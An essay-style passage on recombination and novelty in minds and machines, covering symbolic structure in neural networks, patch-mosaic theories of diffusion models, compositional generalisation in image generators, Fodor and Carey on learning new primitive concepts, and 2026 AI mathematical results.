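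### What the success of networks says about human minds

People can combine ideas freely, produce endless new sentences and learn from a few examples. Many researchers have argued that only a system of symbols could do this, so human thought must use symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) reply that neural networks now have similar abilities, so the abilities are no longer evidence that human minds work with symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. Networks trained by meta-learning have also learned rules from a few examples.

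Griffiths and colleagues accept that gaps remain. Changes in capitalisation or spelling can alter a language model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Models also learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million. Models trained on that little text are much less impressive.

They also accept that the networks learned from data that symbolic systems produced, including language, computer code and mathematics. They therefore think symbols are useful for describing the problems that people and networks solve, but may not describe how either solves them. The rules of arithmetic, for instance, specify the right answer for someone with an abacus and for a pocket calculator, but the two reach it differently.

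The best reply is that successful networks may themselves be symbol systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn always accepted that a network could implement one. If networks succeed because training has given them fillers, roles and a systematic way to combine them, their success isn't a counterexample to the claim that such abilities require symbols. This holds even though the networks had to learn the structure, because, as Noema's *Oceania had always been at war with Eastasia* points out, how a system arises is a separate question from how it operates. Griffiths and colleagues say that evidence of networks implementing symbolic systems could revive the case for symbols. McCoy, who co-wrote their paper, had been looking for symbolic structure inside networks since at least 2019.

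But McCoy and colleagues don't think their results fully support Fodor and Pylyshyn. They argue that networks only approximate symbol systems, because edits to GPT-OSS worked about 90% of the time, and in a true symbol system they would always work. The failures aren't decisive, because the researchers had to guess the roles in their formula, and some edits may have failed because a guess was wrong, even if the model's own symbols were exact. A more serious limit is that they studied only how networks represent sentences, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory is also about the steps that turn one sentence into another.

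Making this reply also means giving up Fodor's claim that the symbols are inborn, because nobody built them into the networks. Defenders of inborn symbols can point to how little data people need, and McCoy and colleagues agree that learning from so little might require a built-in tendency towards symbols. They can also cite infants and animals, which can't have picked up symbols from text, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues count research on animals and child development among their evidence for a language of thought. In *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, Carey (2023) accepts that some thought without language has some of the features that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list, but finds no good evidence that it includes symbols for logical words such as "or". If Carey is right, people may acquire those symbols much as networks do, by learning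 a language that already has them.

Whether human thought uses symbols also depends on what the brain can do. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues that the evidence about neural hardware rules out Fodor's classical version of the language of thought and best supports a nonclassical one. McCoy and colleagues suggest fitting their formula to recordings of brain activity. A good fit would be informative, but researchers couldn't repeat the test that made the GPT-OSS results convincing, which was to put the formula's vectors back into the model and check whether it still gave the right answers.

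## How image generators recombine their training pictures

Pictures allow a more direct test of recombination than sentences do, because researchers can compare each region of a generated picture with the training pictures and look for its source. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They work in four steps:

1. A program takes a training picture, fades it and adds random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the picture remains visible.
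2. The network receives the noisy picture and outputs an estimate of the original.
3. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of the estimate, and repeats this with many pictures and noise levels.
4. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, moves every pixel slightly towards the network's estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

A network that did the second step perfectly could only produce copies of its training pictures. The estimate with the smallest squared error is an average of all the training pictures, weighted by how likely each one is to be the picture behind the noise. At first this average is a blur. Once the new picture drifts towards one training picture, that picture gets more weight, which pulls the new picture closer to it, until the other training pictures have no weight at all.

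### A separate match for every patch

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that new pictures must come from a network's failure to learn this ideal estimate. They trace the failure to two limits of convolutional networks. Such a network calculates its estimate for each pixel using only a patch of nearby pixels. It also does the same calculation everywhere, so the estimate doesn't depend on where the patch lies in the picture, except near the edges.

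Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate that a network with the first limit could make. At each step, it pushes the pixel at location x by this amount:

push(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × [a·Tᵢ(x) − y(x)] / v

wᵢ(x) ∝ exp(−dᵢ(x)² / 2v)

Here y(x) is the pixel's current value and Tᵢ(x) is its value in training picture i. The fraction of the original contrast that remains at this noise level is a, and v = 1 − a² is the variance of the noise. The distance dᵢ(x)² is the sum of the squared differences between the current picture and training picture i, faded by the factor a, within the patch around x. The weights wᵢ(x) add up to 1. The formula compares a patch with the same patch in every training picture and moves its central pixel towards that pixel's value in the pictures that match best.

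If the patch covered the whole picture, every pixel would have the same weights and the result would be a copy. With small patches, the left side of a picture can move towards one training picture while the right side moves towards another. Adding the second limit lets each patch move towards training patches from any location. (The second limit alone would only produce whole training pictures, shifted sideways or up and down.)

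The simplest example has two training pictures, one all white (every pixel is 1) and one all black (every pixel is −1). Suppose the patches are 3 × 3 pixels and a is 0.6, so v is 0.64. If the nine noisy pixels in a patch add up to S, the formula gives white e^(2aS/v) times as much weight as black. A patch with S = 1 is barely lighter than mid-grey, but white has 6.5 times the weight of black, or 87% of the total. The formula therefore pushes the central pixel towards 0.87 × 0.6 − 0.13 × 0.6, or about 0.44, which is on the white side.

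When the noise is gone, every pixel is fully black or fully white and matches the majority of its own patch. A lone white pixel in a black area can't remain, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black, but stripes two pixels wide can. On a canvas of 32 × 32 pixels, we could make each of the 16 two-pixel columns black or white, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible pictures from vertical stripes alone. Kamb and Ganguli call such results patch mosaics.

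### Predicting individual pictures

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two designs of convolutional network trained on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, celebrities' faces, and animals and vehicles. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The formula needs no training, but they had to measure how large the patches should be at each noise level. In the trained networks, patches start large and shrink as the noise decreases.

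The measure of success was r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The reported median for the best network on each set of pictures was 0.94 to 0.96, although the breakdown by network includes lower figures, such as 0.90 for both designs on the animals and vehicles. These results are impressive for a theory that predicts individual pictures rather than just their average properties.

Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. For one such network, trained on the animals and vehicles, the same formula reached a median of 0.77. The theory that the network simply copies training pictures reached 0.48, which makes the formula's result less impressive. Two pictures can evidently agree on where the light and dark areas are without showing the same thing. In the largest group of outputs, the network seemed to have turned the formula's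 muddled mosaic into a recognisable object, for example by separating it from a smoother background. The theory behind the formula doesn't explain how attention does this.

The theory explains a well-known fault of image generators, drawing the wrong number of limbs. The networks trained on pictures of clothes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same mistakes when started from the same noise. In the last stages, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so whether one region becomes a trouser leg doesn't depend on how many legs the rest of the picture has.

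Too little training data could have a similar effect. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models need more data to learn how large features fit together than to learn how small ones do. With a moderate amount of data, their outputs are coherent up to a certain scale but not as a whole.

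### Where the patches come from

Researchers disagree about why networks rely on nearby pixels. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the training pictures rather than the networks' convolutional design. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so even a simple linear formula fitted to photographs relies mostly on nearby pixels. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the same kind of formula relies on distant pixels when fitted to aligned faces. Imperceptible edits to the training pictures also change which pixels a network relies on.

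Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, reply that the network's design matters as well as the data. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version that drew on a larger area, or patch, around each pixel mostly copied training pictures, and one that drew on a smaller patch produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the network's capacity blurred the faces without changing the patches, so patch size is only part of the explanation.

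These results seem to conflict with the finding that networks of different designs often produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise when trained on the same data (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026, *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*). The amount of data may explain the conflict, since a network can easily memorise 1,000 faces.

Networks can produce nearly identical pictures even when they learned from separate parts of a data set, with no training pictures in common. This is a problem for a literal reading of the mosaic theory, because networks that copied patches from different pictures should produce different mosaics. The small patches may be so common that both parts of the data set contain close equivalents. A patch would then represent a regularity in the data more than a memory of one picture. Niedoba and colleagues also predicted networks' outputs more accurately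 when they replaced sharp-edged patches with patches that weight some pixels more than others, which makes the patches seem even less like separate pieces.

### Patches and Hume's operations

The mosaic mechanism splits pictures and joins the pieces, as Hume thought the imagination does. It also limits which pieces can go side by side, because overlapping patches have to agree, and Hume left out any such limit. But its only built-in change is moving a patch to a new location. It has no operation for enlarging, shrinking or turning a patch, so it would not produce a horse the size of a fly from patches of full-sized horses.

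A version of the copy principle also holds more strictly for this mechanism than Hume thought it did for people. Early estimates blend many patches, but Kamb and Ganguli prove that each pixel of the finished picture has the same value as a pixel in the training set. If one shade of blue were missing from the training pictures, the finished picture would never contain it, whereas Hume thought a person could imagine the missing shade.

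The biggest difference is in what counts as a part. Hume's examples use wings, horses and mountains, and people seem to divide objects where one part meets another. A patch 5 pixels wide, however, might contain the edge of a sleeve and some background. The formula selects the patch because its pixels match, without identifying any of it as part of a sleeve. Kamb and Ganguli's theory therefore explains how a picture can be new, but not how anyone could ask for a particular new thing.

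### Asking for an unseen combination

Designers train the network on labeled pictures so that people can request specific images. Researchers can leave some combinations of labels out of the training and request them later. Hedayati, Beaty and Wyble (2021), in *Seeking the Building Blocks of Visual Imagery and Creativity*, did this with a small network that wasn't a diffusion model. It learned to draw red digits from 0 to 4 and green digits from 5 to 9. When they asked for a green 2, the closest it came was a green 7, even though the green 5s and 7s had taught it to put green pixels everywhere a green 2 needs them.

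Diffusion models can do better at producing unseen combinations. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They trained a model on four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. It learned these first. After about 20 passes through the data, it began to produce unseen combinations that differed from a training picture in only one attribute, such as large blue triangles. Small blue triangles, which differ from every training picture in at least two attributes, appeared suddenly after about 40 passes.

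Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden improvement by the way probabilities multiply. If a model gets each of three attributes right 60% of the time, independently, it gets all three right only 22% of the time (0.6³). At 90% each, it gets all three right 73% of the time. Steady progress on each attribute therefore looks like a jump when all three must be right. Some of the jump comes from the scoring method, since a measure that gave credit for each attribute separately rose more smoothly.

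A small change to the training set made the model fail. Okawa and colleagues replaced the small red circles with small blue triangles, so that every small object was a triangle. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Training it further on an extra combination didn't help, and adding small circles to the training made it lose other things it had learned. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, could recolour lizards, but when asked to recolour pandas it changed the lighting or the background instead. A similar problem may explain this, since its training pictures probably rarely showed pandas in other colours.

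Aragam, Lyu and Yang (2026) proved in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on data in which each factor varies separately can learn to generate all the combinations. With 20 factors that can each be shifted or not, 21 kinds of training data would be enough to learn more than a million combinations.

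In practice, networks often need training on more than the minimum number of combinations. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on coloured shapes and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. Accuracy on unseen pairs was about 40% when a shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Adding more pictures of the same pairs didn't reliably help. The models therefore learned to separate colour from shape only when each shape appeared in enough colours. They combined shape with number poorly however many pairs they were trained on, usually because they drew shapes that touched and merged.

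### Enlarging and moving

Sethi and colleagues also tested changes close to Hume's augmenting and diminishing. They gave the networks exact values, such as a radius in pixels, and tested them on values absent from training. These networks used attention, so Kamb and Ganguli's theory doesn't directly apply to them.

| What varied | Values in training | Correct on new values within the range | Correct on values outside it |
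|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | A central square | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Angle | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number | 2 to 7 circles | – | 52.5% |

The networks could make circles slightly larger or smaller than any they had seen, but only up to a radius of about 24 pixels and down to about 3. Training on more pictures didn't extend this range. Angle was the exception. In four of ten training runs, the networks handled every new angle well, perhaps because angles repeat after a full turn and the new ones were never far from familiar ones.

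The high scores within the range don't show that a network can fill a gap like Hume's missing shade, because a drawn circle passed if it overlapped the correct one by at least 90%. If the requested radius was 12.5 pixels, a copy of a training circle with a radius of 12 would overlap the correct circle by 92% and pass.

Moving an object to an unfamiliar position also made its shape less accurate. In a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour together, shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32% when the position was outside the training range, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Shape therefore partly depends on position in this model, contrary to Hume's view that moving a part leaves it unchanged.

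The format of a request can determine whether a model generalises. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on scenes with one to three objects and gave them the location of each object. A model that received the locations as marks on a grid could sometimes draw as many as seven objects, while one that received them as a list never drew more than three. In the successful model, each region of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby marks. When Bradley forced another model that had failed to work this way, it drew nine objects.

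So locality causes extra trouser legs but also helps a model draw more objects than any of its training pictures contain. In the second case, the marks specify where every object goes, so the model can draw each region without using the total number of objects. This solution is harder to apply to a request such as "a watercolour of a cat", because "watercolour" affects every pixel. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model, Bradley found little separation between the parts of a request in the pixels, but some evidence of it in the model's internal features.

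Other requests involve parts that interact. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the example of a peacock eating rice. They prove that, in their model of how pictures arise, a network can generate this scene without having seen it if it has learned each interaction elsewhere. For instance, it could learn from pictures of chickens how a beak picks up rice. On this account, some of the instructions for joining parts are also learned parts.

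### Binding errors in current generators

Someone who asks for a red cube and a blue ball may get a blue cube or a ball with red patches, mistakes known as binding errors. According to *CoBind* (2026), current generators still make systematic mistakes with several objects, attributes and relations.

The best systems now make fewer of these errors. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports that, in a comparison using prompts with many coloured and textured objects, GPT-Image-2 and Hunyuan matched all the colours and materials to the right objects, while GLM-Image and Z-Image-Turbo let some spread to the wrong ones. Those two still scored 0.87 and 0.90 for binding overall.

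*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four commercial generators on 48 difficult descriptions of real photographs. One AI model wrote the marking criteria and another applied them. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, and both lost points mainly for miscounted objects and impossible geometry. Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored about 65. Because the descriptions came from photographs, the test measures how accurately generators follow complicated requests more than how well they handle new combinations.

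One description was of a mailbox shaped like a car, with a green frame, four black and yellow tyres and a street address. All four generators wrote the address correctly, but FLUX.2 and Ideogram drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels. FLUX.2's picture had nearly every part right, including the colours, the frame and exactly four wheels, but the parts did not form a car.

### Similar mistakes in people

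Children make a mistake much like the mailbox on wheels when they draw a house with wings but leave the wings as separate shapes. Adults also make binding errors, at least in memory, where they may recall a feature but assign it to the wrong object. These adult errors are weak evidence that people and image generators fail for the same reason, because the adults had to remember what they saw, while a generator has the whole request available as it works.

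People and diffusion models also benefit from similar training. In the task with coloured animals, people generalised more often after practising one feature at a time. Okawa and colleagues' model succeeded when its training pictures changed one attribute at a time and failed when size and shape changed together.

Extra limbs show a clearer difference between image generators and people. People usually give even imaginary alien animals matching sides. A person might give an alien three arms on purpose, but is unlikely to add the third because they lost track of the first two. The closest human parallel may be the patients with hippocampal damage whose imagined scenes were fragmented.

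The order of difficulty also differs between children and networks. Children who draw impossible houses change the size and shape of parts before they start adding parts from other categories. Sethi and colleagues' networks combined colours with shapes perfectly after enough practice but could hardly generate unfamiliar sizes. The difference may come less from the operations available to each than from what each has been exposed to. A child sees the same house from across the street and from the end of the road, so its apparent size varies while everything else about it stays the same.

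## Whether recombination can reach anything new in kind

Hume thought people need a new sensation or feeling to have an idea that they couldn't produce by rearranging their existing materials. A child who has seen houses from many distances can easily imagine a tiny one without a new sensation. Fodor went further than Hume and argued that people can't learn a new primitive concept at all.

### Fodor's argument

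Fodor first published the argument in 1975 and restated it thirty years later at a symposium. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, provide the transcript. The original version has three premises:

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and confirming the hypothesis.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts they already have.
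3. Most concepts are primitive, so nobody can state them in simpler terms.

A child can learn "uncle" by testing the hypothesis that an uncle is a parent's brother. To learn "red" this way, the child would have to test the hypothesis that "red" applies to red things, which requires already having the concept of red. The first two premises imply that nobody learns a primitive concept, and the third implies that this is true of most of our concepts.

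Critics have mostly attacked the third premise. At the symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler accepted that adults' concepts are hard to break down but said that infants' concepts are much easier. In her account, the concept of an animal begins as something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. She thinks about 16 inborn spatial primitives, such as "contact" and "into a container", are enough to get such concepts started. She also noted that some children make no progress with colours until they are three. If she is right, colours, which were Hume's favourite examples of simple ideas, become concepts relatively late.

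Fodor's 2005 version doesn't need the third premise. He claims that anyone who can think about something as a certain kind of thing already has the concept of that kind. To test whether a bachelor is an unmarried man, a learner has to think about unmarried men, and in his view anyone who can do that already has the concept of a bachelor. If so, nobody can learn any concept, even one with a definition. Fodor adds that unlearned concepts needn't be inborn. People might acquire them as a duckling acquires an attachment to its mother, through an experience that triggers the change without serving as evidence for a hypothesis.

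The new version makes the conclusion less interesting. A person who has the concepts "unmarried" and "man" may never have combined them, and most people would call it learning when that person first does. Deigan (2022), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that a mind that generates hypotheses partly at random could stumble on a thought it couldn't have produced at will, just as a beginner can hit the bullseye once without having the ability to hit it. The mind could then keep the thought because it fits the evidence. This explains how people could learn concepts made of parts, but a random generator still needs some parts to start with, so the original argument about primitives still holds.

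Hume's account avoids that argument by rejecting the first premise. Someone who tastes pineapple for the first time gets the idea by copying the taste, without testing any hypothesis. But this only helps with ideas that have a matching sensation. The psychologist Susan Carey considers Hume's project hopeless for most words. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), she gives "cause", "good", "seven", "gold" and "dog" as examples of words whose meanings nobody can express in perceptual features.

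### Learning without a hypothesis

Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, also rejects the first premise, using the indigo bunting as a counterexample. Indigo buntings migrate by the stars, but the part of the sky that indicates north changes over thousands of years, so evolution could hardly have built in a map. A nestling watches the night sky turn, finds the centre of rotation and remembers the stars around it. In planetarium experiments, the biologist Stephen Emlen made the sky turn around a different point, and the birds later treated that point as north. The birds considered no alternatives and didn't build "north" out of simpler symbols.

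Carey thinks people learn kinds of object almost as directly. A person who sees a kangaroo for the first time stores how it looks and forms a concept of anything of the same kind as that animal. The stored look doesn't define the kind, because the person would accept that some kangaroos look different or even that this one was a mutant raccoon. Carey therefore considers "kangaroo" a new primitive.

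Part of this dispute is about the word "learning". Fodor would say that the bunting acquires its concept of north without learning it. Carey counts as learning any process that changes what an animal represents in response to relevant information. The choice of word doesn't matter much for the question of limits, because if a single encounter can add a part that the person couldn't have built from the others, the stock of parts isn't fixed. Margolis and Laurence (2011) agree in *Beyond the building blocks model* that people can learn new primitives in several ways.

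A defender of a fixed stock of primitive concepts can say that "same kind as that animal" combines the inborn concept of a kind with a pointer to something seen. The bird's concept of north likewise fills a place that evolution had prepared. Carey accepts that both cases depend on a prepared place, and regards them as the easy way to get a new primitive. She therefore relies more on a case where she thinks there was no such place.

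### How children come to understand counting

Carey argues that infants have two ways to represent number. They can keep track of up to three objects by using one mental symbol for each, but they have no symbol for "three". They can also estimate larger quantities, but not precisely enough to distinguish 10 from 11. Toddlers add a third resource from language, the difference between "a", "some" and "all". None of these can represent exactly seven. Carey calls the process that gets children from there to counting bootstrapping, and describes it in steps:

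1. Shortly after turning two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at objects. The words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d".
2. They learn that "one" means one, but treat every other number word as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", then "three" and "four". For each word, they remember a model set, such as a pair, and check whether other sets match it item for item.
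3. While counting three things, they notice that the last word they say is the word they already use for sets of three.
4. They line up two orders, the order of the words and the order of sets that grow by one item.
5. They conclude that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before it.

The process takes a year and a half to two years after children learn to recite the list. Until the last step, children who know "three" can't fetch five objects on request or say how many there are when someone adds one to a set of five. A child who fails one such test fails the others too, which suggests that they lack the concept and aren't just confused by the task. Adults who have no list of number words, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, also show no sign of representing larger numbers exactly.

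The philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor in the commentary *Innate and Learned* (Rey, 2014). According to Carey, Rey distinguishes having a concept from being able to use it now. On his view, a child who will one day think about seven already has the concept, and bootstrapping only makes it available. Carey replies that this makes the claim empty, because nobody denies that people have the potential to form every concept they eventually form, and the same would be true of a mind that started with nothing.

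Rey has a stronger objection to the last step. The words a child already understands, up to "four", fit the rule "each word means one more", but they also fit "each word means one more up to six, and two more after that". Children never consider the second rule, so something in them must favour the first, and the concept of "one more" is an obvious candidate. Carey answers that all learning has constraints, which psychologists have to discover, and that infants already update their mental symbols when someone adds an object. Her answer reasonably explains why children choose the right rule, but it also makes the result look more like something built from existing parts.

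Steven Piantadosi and colleagues showed in 2012 how a learner could build number concepts from simpler ones. Their computer model starts with concepts of sets of one to four, the order of the number words, and logical tools, including the ability to apply a rule to its own result. Its search through more than 11,000 hypotheses produces this rule: if a set has one item, say "one"; otherwise remove an item, count what is left and say the next word. Counting three toys this way means removing two, saying "one" for the toy that remains, and moving on two words to "three". The model learns "one", "two" and "three" in the same order as children before it finds the general rule, and it does so without adding any primitives to those it started with.

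Carey objects that nobody has shown three-year-olds have these logical tools, but says she would withdraw her claim about this case if they have everything required. Her later review found no good evidence of symbols for "or" in creatures without language. This gives some support to her doubts, although three-year-olds do have language. So counting is good evidence that children come to think things they couldn't think before, but whether "seven" is a new primitive depends on what logic they start with.

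### Features that people learn to see

Experiments on perception test this more directly, because experimenters can control which parts people learn to notice. In 1997, Philippe Schyns and Luc Rodet found that the order in which people learned categories changed what they treated as a part. They taught people three categories of "Martian cells". Cells in the first category contained a blob of a certain shape, cells in the second contained a different blob, and cells in the third contained the two blobs joined together. Some people learned the third category last, and others learned it first. Everyone then saw cells that contained both blobs, but apart. People who had learned the third category last tended to put these cells in it, as if it meant "has both". People who had learned it first tended not to, as if they had learned the joined blobs as one larger shape.

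Robert Goldstone showed in 2000 that practice can fuse parts. People sorted doodles into categories, and had to check five segments to sort some of the doodles correctly. With practice, they became much faster if the segments always appeared in the same order and so could form a single shape, but not if the order varied. After long practice, they responded faster than they should have been able to by perceiving the five segments independently and then combining the results.

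These are new parts in that people use them as units, but they aren't new in the sense that matters to Fodor, because a program could define the fused shape by listing its segments and their positions. By the same reasoning, though, nearly everything we see would be a grouping, since colour vision begins with only three kinds of receptor cell in the eye. Carey distinguishes the primitives a mind starts with from the ones it currently uses. Practice adds to the second kind. It makes no sense to ask whether practice adds to the first kind in adults, since nobody can change what they started with.

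Fused shapes also don't let someone describe anything they couldn't already describe in principle, but they do change what the person notices. Someone who sees the joined blobs as one shape has no reason to wonder what the blobs would look like apart.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Margaret Boden's theory of creativity allows for ideas that are new in kind. She distinguishes combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways from two kinds of creativity that depend on a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules, such as tonal music or Euclid's geometry. One is exploring the space to find new things its rules already allow, as a composer does when writing another piece in a familiar key. The other is transforming the space by changing a rule, so that people can think things the old rules excluded. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they gave up Euclid's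 assumption that exactly one line through a point not on a given line is parallel to it.

Some creative work is clearly recombination. The psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak kept notes on how he wrote his poem "The Sifter". In *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025), he traces it to a line about ashes from a television series, workers he had seen sifting the ruins of burnt houses, and the gaze of his newborn son. He was stuck for months until he decided to alternate rhymed stanzas with the bare style of classical Asian poetry, both familiar to him. He found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, which led him to the image of last year's first snowflake. Two expert poets, who didn't know which poem was whose, found Holyoak's more nuanced than one that GPT-5 wrote in seconds from the same prompt.

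Holyoak concludes that we should distinguish human from artificial creativity by how people create, which he thinks involves emotion and experience. That may be right, but his account of his own process mostly describes finding old material and choosing what to join. The account is also one person's report about one poem, and people can't observe everything their minds do.

Even transformation, which looks like a better candidate for something new in kind, can be described as recombination. Non-Euclidean geometry replaces "exactly one parallel" with "more than one parallel" or "no parallel", and every word in these rules was already familiar. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that transforming a space is the same as exploring a larger space of sets of rules. On this view, an idea can lie outside one space and inside another, so whether someone has gone beyond the existing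 possibilities depends on which space we mean.

### Estimating what lies off the line

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) offers a mathematical version of the idea that people can go beyond everything they have seen. Suppose we know a function's values at some points. Interpolation estimates its values between those points, as the man in Hume's example does when he fills the gap in a series of blues. Extrapolation estimates values past the last known point. Ord adds a third task, hyperpolation, which estimates the function in a direction in which the known points don't vary.

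Estimating a function at a new position is interpolation if that position is a weighted sum of the known points' positions, with weights that add up to 1 and none negative. It is extrapolation if some of the weights have to be negative, and hyperpolation if no weights that add up to 1 can produce the position. For example, if every known point has a *y* coordinate of 20, every such sum does too, so estimating the function at *y* = 25 is hyperpolation.

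Ord's main example starts with a wavy curve. Scientists have measured the height of a surface along the line *y* = 20 and found that it fits this formula:

height = cos(√(*x*² + 400))

The number 400 in the formula is 20². If we replace it with *y*², the part under the root becomes the squared distance from (0, 0), and the formula becomes the cosine of that distance. The surface is then a circular ripple, like the one around a stone dropped in a pond, and the original curve is a straight cut through it along the line *y* = 20. At *x* = 15 on this line, the distance from the centre is √(225 + 400) = 25 and the height is 0.99. The ripple has the same height at every point 25 units from the centre, including (0, 25), which is not on the line.

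Other surfaces fit the measurements equally well. All of those in the table match the curve exactly along the whole line.

| Surface | Formula | Height at (0, 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple around (0, 0) | cos(√(*x*² + *y*²)) | 0.99 |
| Ripple around (0, 40) | cos(√(*x*² + (*y* − 40)²)) | −0.76 |
| The same curve at every *y* | cos(√(*x*² + 400)) | 0.41 |
| A stretched pattern | cos(√(*x*² + 20*y*)) | −0.93 |

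They all fit the data, so the choice depends on which is simplest. Ord conjectures that the ripple around (0, 0) is the best answer, because the whole surface has a simpler formula than the slice. He thinks hyperpolation may give a definite answer only in cases like this.

The example shows we can make a reasonable guess about places that no mixture of the data would reach. But the scientists already know that there is a second dimension and that *y* was 20, whereas inventors often have to work out for themselves which dimension is missing. And although the ripple is not a mixture of data points, its formula is a recombination of mathematical operations the scientists had used before: a cosine, a root, a sum and two squares.

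### What AI was supposed to be unable to do

Ord suggested in 2024 that AI systems were poor at hyperpolation and that this limited their creativity. He thought even the best had not clearly shown the originality of the Beatles' *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band*. As suggestive evidence, he noted that there seemed to be no examples of large general-purpose models producing new results in mathematics or science. He made an exception for models that turn a photograph into a short film, which requires estimating pixels at times for which the model has no data. These models learn from many pairs of a picture and its continuation, so in Ord's terms they learn to hyperpolate pictures, probably by interpolating between examples of hyperpolation.

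Others made a stronger claim the same year. They compared ideas to vectors, whose "span" is everything we can reach by stretching and adding them. They argued that people sometimes add an idea that enlarges the span, while a neural network can only recombine what it learned from, because each layer only combines the outputs of the layer before. They gave the example of deaf children in Nicaragua. A few hundred of them, who had known only the gestures they used at home, created a language with its own grammar within about a decade of meeting at a new school.

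The comparison with vectors fails because a network's nodes pass their sums through a nonlinear function, which takes the output outside the span of the inputs. Suppose the input is a number *x* and each node outputs its sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If one node receives *x* and another receives −*x*, their outputs add up to 3 both when *x* is 3 and when *x* is −3, which is not true of any multiple of *x*. Fodor would see the children's language as evidence of inborn structure, in which case it doesn't show that people can exceed what they were born with.

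The lack of new results didn't last. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and related fields, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems in which many constraints have to hold at once (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). It states, roughly, that even a poor approximate answer to such a problem can be extremely hard to find. Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She described the code as built by a strange recursive construction and unlike those her field had used. A code here is a way of writing a solution with so much repetition that a few spot checks reveal most errors.

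Other results that autumn surprised specialists. Aaronson reports a faster way to multiply large grids of numbers that takes a completely different approach from earlier methods. He also reports a solution to a problem he had helped to pose, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the computer-checkable proof is 17 million lines long.

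These proofs remove Ord's evidence, so his suggestion is now outdated. If the absence of discoveries in 2024 was evidence against AI systems, the discoveries of 2026 must be evidence in their favour. Even if the systems merely search through an enormous number of combinations and keep those that work, evolution does the same, and Ord gives it as an example of successful hyperpolation. Mutations rearrange the four letters of DNA, mostly at random, and the environment determines which of the resulting animals survive. If evolution can reach wings and eyes this way, a machine should be able to reach a new code.

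### New to a field and new in kind

However, the proofs don't refute the recombination view. Lean, the language used to check many of them, requires every step to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules and every new term to be defined using older ones. Moshkovitz's bizarre code must therefore be a combination of familiar mathematical parts, at least in the version Lean checked. She called it new because nobody in her field had thought of that combination or anything much like it.

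Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Being new in either sense doesn't settle whether an idea is a recombination. A three-year-old who comes to understand "seven" has an idea that others already have, yet on Carey's account it contains a new primitive. A backpack with cactus thorns may be new in history, but it is a simple combination of two things. An expert's surprise depends on what other experts have tried, so it measures an idea's distance from previous work, not whether its parts are old.

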